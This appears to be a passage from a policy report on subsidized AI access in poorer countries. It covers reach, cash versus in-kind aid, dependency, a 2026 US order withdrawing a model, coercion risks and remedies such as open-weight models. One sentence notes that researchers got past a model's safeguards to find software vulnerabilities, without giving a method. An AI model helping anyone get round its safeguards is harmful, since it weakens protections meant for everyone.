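There is a good case that subsidized AI models would not reach many people in poorer countries. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Around 85% of the region's population lives within range of mobile internet, but most of them do not use it. Levine reports in *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything* that fewer than half of adults in Sierra Leone own a mobile phone, and many of those phones can only call and text.

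Language and digital skills also affect what users gain. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* discusses a pilot by GiveDirectly, a charity best known for giving cash to poor households. A reader asked why participants did not just use free commercial chatbots. The reply was that many had no smartphone before the pilot, digital literacy was fairly low, and free products supported too few languages, particularly for voice notes.

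Sub-Saharan Africa has about 92 mobile phones per 100 people, and a chatbot that responds to ordinary sentences is easier to learn than most software. But even small costs still deter people. Levine describes a service in Sierra Leone, AfriGPT, that charges $0.44 for a month of unlimited messages or $0.03 for a day. Many people buy a single day once every few months. Levine thinks the strongest constraint is probably budget, especially the cost of enough mobile data to use AI over the internet. If so, subsidizing data could reach people whom a free ChatGPT plan would miss.

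The price of the model itself matters most for heavy use, such as running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Suppose an agent reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 while sorting out a small firm's accounts. At the list prices of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, that job costs $20, as much as a month of ChatGPT Plus.

### Whom a subsidy would reach

In *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, Donner distinguishes six ways people reach a language model. The table adds who would benefit if a sponsor subsidized each one.

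| Way of reaching a model | Who pays now | Who would gain from a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The user | People with a device, a connection and an account |
| API | The developer, by the token | Developers, and their users if prices fall or the service grows |
| Institution's licence | An employer, university or government | Staff and students |
| Feature in another company's app | The app maker | The app's users, who may not know which model they are using |
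| Feature of a large platform, such as WhatsApp or Google Search | The platform | Few new people, since it is already free |
| Open model on one's own hardware | The user | Skilled users who need computing power |

The giveaways in India subsidized subscriptions, but in the African trials, students in Sierra Leone used Gemini through their schools and patients in Kenya never saw the AI. The Kenyan clinic's model cost an average of $0.04 per patient, so even a 75% discount would have saved only $0.03 each. Installing a record system and training staff to use it are much bigger obstacles for a clinic that still keeps paper records.

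A subsidy also affects how good a tool people get. In *Agentic Inequality* (2025, revised August 2026), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues separate inequality in access to AI agents into three parts: whether someone can use an agent at all, how capable it is, and how many they can run. They expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. A discounted basic plan helps people get an agent but does little to give them more capable agents or let them run more of them.

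Sharp and colleagues note that several modest agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent, particularly if they use different models or tools. This could make a limited budget go further, since $48 buys two million tokens from Fable 5.2 or 160 million from Claude Haiku 5.5. But the advantage shrinks when the agents are alike, because they tend to produce the same answers. Someone also has to coordinate the agents.

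### Would the benefits spread anyway?

Subsidies would be unnecessary if the market delivered the same benefits almost as soon. Dennis and colleagues treat this as a serious possibility, citing falling API prices and hundreds of millions of downloads of Meta's Llama 2 model across more than 150 countries. Some groups already use AI almost universally. About 92% of Latin American students surveyed by the Digital Education Council in 2026 said they used generative AI, according to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*.

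In the Kenyan clinics, patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, after adjustment, which is more than the $0.04 cost of the model. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, and it leaves out the cost of installing and maintaining the system. But if the saving is real, the clinics have a reason to buy the tool even without a subsidy.

For ordinary chat and small API models, the objection that subsidies are redundant is mostly right. ChatGPT's text chats are already free and unlimited, so a donor who paid for them would add little. For more capable models, a subsidy mainly gives people earlier access. If today's frontier abilities reach free plans in two years, the subsidy is worth whatever people can do with them in the meantime. Earlier access could matter a great deal to a student about to sit a final exam, but much less to a ministry that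 needs three years to digitize its records.

Waiting for AI to get cheaper does more harm when users are competing with others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents lose out in negotiations with stronger ones. A shopkeeper whose free agent improves every year may still get worse terms from a wholesaler whose better agent improves just as fast. Falling prices would not solve this, and a subsidy would help only if it paid for an agent nearly as good as the wholesaler's.

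### Would people rather have cash?

Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer cash to in-kind aid of the same value, because they can spend cash on whatever they need most. Someone in India who receives $54 could spend it on a year of ChatGPT Go or on school books.

Suppose a trader would pay at most $15 for a year of an OpenAI plan that sells for $54. A donor who buys the plan at full price spends $54 on something worth $15 to the trader, who would be much better off with the cash. But if the trader's use costs OpenAI only $10 in computing power, OpenAI can give the plan away and provide $15 of value for $10, which is better than giving $10 in cash. OpenAI also loses no sale, since the trader would not have paid $54. If the trader used the plan heavily and cost OpenAI $20, cash would be better.

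Whether free access is better than cash therefore depends on who pays and how much. A company can give away spare capacity efficiently, but a donor should not pay close to the list price for people who would not buy the product themselves. In this example, $44 of the donor's $54 would go to OpenAI's margin. A donor who bargained the price down to $12 would do more good than by giving users the same amount in cash. For someone who would have bought the plan anyway, a free year is as good as $54 in cash, because it frees that money for other things.

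What people will pay is an imperfect measure of what they gain. The trader may offer only $15 because money is short or the product is unfamiliar. A nurse's subscription could benefit patients who pay nothing for it. Willingness to pay can also overstate the gain, as with the Kenyan entrepreneurs who did worse after taking AI advice. Dennis and colleagues also expect distributing cash worldwide to involve more legal and logistical hurdles than providing access through software.

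The same choice arises for public services. At $0.04 per patient, AI advice for a million clinic visits would cost $40,000. The Kenyan patients without AI support spent an average of $3.85 each on antibiotics, so the same sum would cover antibiotics for about 10,000 people. A health ministry could spend cash on whichever it needed more, but could spend API credits only on the advice.

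## Does subsidized access make countries dependent?

A country depends on an AI supplier when it relies on a service that it cannot easily replace and whose price, terms or continued supply it cannot influence. Heavy use alone does not make a user dependent. A student who uses ChatGPT every day but could switch to Gemini in an afternoon is not dependent on it. A health ministry that has connected one model to its patient records and trained nurses to use it is dependent, because it may need a year to change. Subsidies make dependency more likely because people build on services they would not have bought at full price.

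Critics worry that the price may rise later, that the provider or its government may withdraw the service, that free foreign products may undercut local developers, and that outsiders may set the terms.

### When the price rises

Introductory prices for AI often have an end date. In India, ChatGPT Go is free for a year and then becomes a paid plan. In 2026, Google halved the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash for developers, but only until 31 December. A start-up in Nairobi that based its own prices on that discount will pay twice as much for the model from January.

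The damage depends on the cost of switching suppliers. Suppose a clinic network pays $40,000 a year for AI advice, and testing and connecting another model would cost $100,000. If the supplier doubled its price, switching to a rival at the old price would save $40,000 a year. The network would need two and a half years to recover the cost of switching, so many managers would pay the higher price instead.

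Competition limits how far suppliers can exploit this dependence. Dennis and colleagues note that prices per token fell even as training costs rose, though they warn that economies of scale could leave fewer competitors. Buyers of ordinary models currently have many alternatives and usually get some warning before prices rise.

### When access is withdrawn

In June 2026, foreign users lost access to two frontier models without warning. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, predecessors of the current 5.2 models, on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg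 Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). American organizations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June, the government approved its return to a group that Fortune (2026) put at over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Four days later, Anthropic was still discussing access for international partners. Before the order, selected organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026).

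This case shows that a government can cut foreigners off from a frontier model within hours. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a cutoff does, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much more disruptive.

While the order was in force, G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The leaders of Brazil, India and Kenya also attended the summit in Evian, but Reuters does not say whether their countries would have qualified. The order ended two weeks later, which removed the immediate need for an exemption.

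African governments learned of the order from the news, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. It notes that Africa already relies on American, European and Chinese companies for telecommunications networks, cloud computing and digital identity systems. A service that uses a foreign model through a foreign cloud can therefore fail at several points.

Companies also exclude some countries, but not all the same ones. In January 2025, Gemini was available in both Venezuela and Libya, ChatGPT in Libya but not Venezuela, and Claude in neither, according to lists that Dennis and colleagues compiled.

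### Local developers and outside terms

An Indian company that wants to sell a chatbot for ₹200 a month has to compete with unlimited free text chats from ChatGPT, which OpenAI can fund from richer markets. ChatGPT's app revenue fell during the giveaways, but this is only indirect evidence of harm to local companies, because the lost sales were OpenAI's.

The type of subsidy matters. Free consumer subscriptions compete with local chatbots, but discounted API access lowers costs for local developers who build on foreign models.

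Contract conditions could do more damage than low prices. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of a ban on developing competing models and a requirement to use the provider's cloud. They cite a precedent from the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, where restrictive intellectual property clauses made it harder for recipient countries to adapt green technology to local needs.

Even without such conditions, users in poorer countries have little influence over the rules. Fable 5 came with a requirement that Anthropic keep customer data for 30 days, which could be a problem for a hospital with strict privacy rules. To get the June order lifted, Anthropic added a filter that also flags harmless coding requests more often. A programmer in Accra has to work with that filter, although it came out of talks between Anthropic and the US government.

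Participation in international AI rule-making is similarly uneven. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations review of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 members, which have 9% of the world's people, were parties to all seven, and 118 countries were in none.

### Speed, vetting and advertising

Another argument, made in 2026, is that price is no longer the only barrier to the newest capabilities. OpenAI previewed an "Ultrafast" mode that ran its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens per second, about 14 times the standard speed. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes 0.4 seconds instead of nearly six. The longer delay is fine for an essay but awkward on a telephone advice line, so a developer limited to the standard speed may be unable to offer the same product as one with the faster mode.

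Vetting is a different kind of barrier. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for offensive security work, only through a partner programme. The partners it named included Accenture, IBM, KPMG and CrowdStrike, but no African company.

Advertising separates users less sharply, since people on ad-supported plans can often use the same model as others. OpenAI introduced ads in the United States, then in countries including Brazil, Mexico and Japan, before any African country. African users may therefore get an ad design that the company has already settled elsewhere.

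A sponsor could pay for faster service or an ad-free plan where a company sells one, but getting users through vetting would require an agreement about who qualifies.

### How reliance could become coercion

Dennis and colleagues describe how access could be used for coercion. A leading AI state grants access on good terms, and the recipient comes to rely on the models for economic growth and public services. The leading state then threatens to withdraw access unless the recipient adopts a policy it would otherwise refuse.

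A threat to cut off access works only if giving in costs the government less than losing the service. Suppose losing a model would cost a government $50 million in disruption and replacement. It might accept a demand that costs it $40 million. If a tested backup cut the loss to $5 million, it could refuse that demand.

A subsidy can make a threat to cut off access more credible, because a provider loses revenue when it cuts off a paying country but saves computing power when it cuts off one that uses the service for free. The provider would still lose potential customers, and other countries might look for a safer supplier.

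Dennis and colleagues also describe a form of coercion that does not require earlier reliance. A leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions. The June order and the talks about trusted partners happened in that sequence, but Reuters does not report that Washington asked for anything in return, and the government cited national security as its reason.

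The June 2026 case shows that a model can be withdrawn, but no state used that withdrawal to force a policy change. For that risk, Dennis and colleagues rely on comparisons with oil and financial infrastructure, which states already use to extract concessions. They also note the simpler danger that a donor might break its promise. A country that had planned its services around the promised access could then be worse off than if it had never received the offer.

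### Access in exchange for safety

Supporters of strategic benefit sharing argue that conditions on access can benefit both sides. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes an arrangement in which the US gives allied states monitored access to private frontier models, and those states take steps at home to stop weaponized AI from spreading. The access compensates them for the burden of regulation, and everyone gains from the lower risk. The essay's historical model is the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe while strengthening alliances and creating markets for American goods.

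One way to tell whether an agreement is coercive is to check whether a country that refuses it would lose something it already relies on, rather than keep what it had before. A fair bargain can become coercive over time, because a country that was free to decline in the first year may be unable to leave by the fifth.

Both the bargain and the threat depend on the provider's control of the API. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to limit the risks of sharing, such as offering a model one to three generations old, filtering its answers, monitoring use, slowing it down and cutting off access at any time. A provider can cut off access to stop someone who is planning a cyberattack, but it can also disconnect a whole country this way.

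The June order shows how hard it is to keep these uses apart. The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Concern about misuse led to every customer losing access, including those who had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Limiting the provider's power to cut off access would help. An agreement could let the provider suspend a suspicious account immediately, but require evidence, notice and a right of appeal before it cut off a ministry or country. Even so, safety rules can entrench inequality. Dennis and colleagues compare them to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which improved security but left a lasting and increasingly resented divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

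The recipient also has to trust the provider to keep its side of the deal. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests international oversight, formal treaties, small reversible steps and penalties agreed in advance, such as assets in escrow that a party loses if it breaks the agreement. For subsidized access, a sponsor could put enough money in escrow to pay for a replacement service. But the essay warns that these tools may fail if advanced AI makes one state so powerful that it can break its promises with few consequences.

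### American and Chinese offers

Countries can also look for another supplier. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's cheap and free models with the G7's talks about restricted access. It reports that during the June order, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said Beijing was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organization. The following month, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to found the organization, according to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese state website.

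Chinese models already have many users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many companies, were all Chinese. It also reported that Chinese open models were popular in many developing countries for their balance of price and performance.

The examples in Chinese state media are weaker evidence of what recipients gain. China Daily's *Chinese AI firms expand South-South local language model cooperation* (2026) describes a Chinese-supported digital assistant at Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecom company, but the assistant was demonstrating services in an exhibition hall. *Chinas KI-Lösungen treiben die Entwicklung im Globalen Süden voran* (2026) describes how State Grid, a Chinese company, uses its own model to monitor power lines in Brazil. The user is State Grid's Brazilian subsidiary, so we can learn little from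 this example about sharing AI with Brazilians.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that benefit sharing has become part of US-Chinese competition and may concentrate power in those two countries. Switching from US to Chinese models would not necessarily end the risk of political control, since Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes both governments as tightening control over frontier models.

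Switching to a Chinese model does not remove American influence either. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that many Chinese models run on American chips. A ministry could therefore replace ChatGPT with a Chinese model and still need American hardware.

### What would reduce dependency

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) describes options for countries outside the leading AI powers, ranging from building their own models to getting structured access to models that others have deployed. Most practical remedies fall between these two, and each protects against different problems.

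| Remedy | Later price rise | Loss of access | Outside terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Protects against higher model fees, but not computing costs | Protects versions already downloaded | Allows local changes, within the licence |
| Second supplier | Gives the buyer an alternative | Helps most if another government has jurisdiction | Gives some choice |
| Notice and price guarantee | Protects for the length of the contract | Does not bind a government | Fixes only what the contract covers |
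| Local hosting of a closed model | Little help | Little help if the provider controls the licence | Can keep data in the country |
| Share in decisions | Depends on the powers granted | Could require notice or review | Addresses the problem directly |

Open-weight models offer the strongest protection against a supplier withdrawing access because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, which matters little for many public services. A supplier can still stop releasing new versions, so the gap could grow.

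Running a model is the harder part. If a ministry rents a server powerful enough for a large open model at $20 an hour, running it all year would cost about $175,000 before paying any engineers. At the Kenyan clinics' rate of $0.04 per visit, that would cover AI advice for 4.4 million visits. Self-hosting therefore makes sense for large, steady use, or if the ministry will pay extra for control. A cheaper option is to use an open model hosted by another company and pay by the token. If that company raises its price or closes, the ministry can move to another host and keep the same model without retraining its staff.

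A second American supplier protects a buyer from a price rise by either company, but not from a government order that covers both. A Chinese or locally hosted open model would be a better backup, provided the buyer tests it regularly. A contract might promise 12 months' notice, but a company cannot promise to disobey its government, and the June order took effect immediately.

A shortage of hardware limits local hosting. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to an African Data Centres Association survey cited in *Chinas KI-Lösungen treiben die Entwicklung im Globalen Süden voran*. US export rules are another obstacle. In November 2026 the US began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block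 China from indirect access to American AI*).

The new rule makes some exceptions for companies headquartered in the US, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company may therefore find it easier to equip a data centre in Jakarta than an Indonesian company would. That could bring more computing power to Indonesia but would leave an American company in control of it.

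A share in decisions is hardest to obtain because the powerful side has to give something up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes the benefit of being invited to help evaluate models from real authority over their deployment, which it treats as a transfer of power. Large markets have the best chance of winning such authority. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, could bargain for both frontier access and the means to develop its own systems. Smaller countries would have to negotiate together, which is one reason to strengthen regional bodies, as *Voice and Access in AI* recommends.

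### The cost of refusing

A country that refuses cheap foreign AI to avoid these risks also gives up its benefits. The students in Sierra Leone who improved in mathematics used an American model, and they would have had none if they had waited for a Sierra Leonean one. A government that refuses may not prevent reliance anyway, since people can still use free applications on their phones.

Building a frontier model is not a realistic alternative for most countries. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that a single training run could require $1 billion of computing power by 2027. A country would also need engineers, data and a reliable power supply, and would have to keep spending as frontier models improved. Smaller models for local languages or particular public services are more affordable, especially if developers start from open-weight models.

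Even the leading states are not self-sufficient. The United States needs cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to control the supply of AI chips, because companies there are part of the supply chain. This gives those four bargaining power that a country receiving free subscriptions lacks. For most poorer countries, a realistic aim is to use foreign models while keeping it easy to switch away from them. A health ministry could keep its records in a format other systems can read, test a backup model every few months and make sure nurses can still work when the AI is unavailable.
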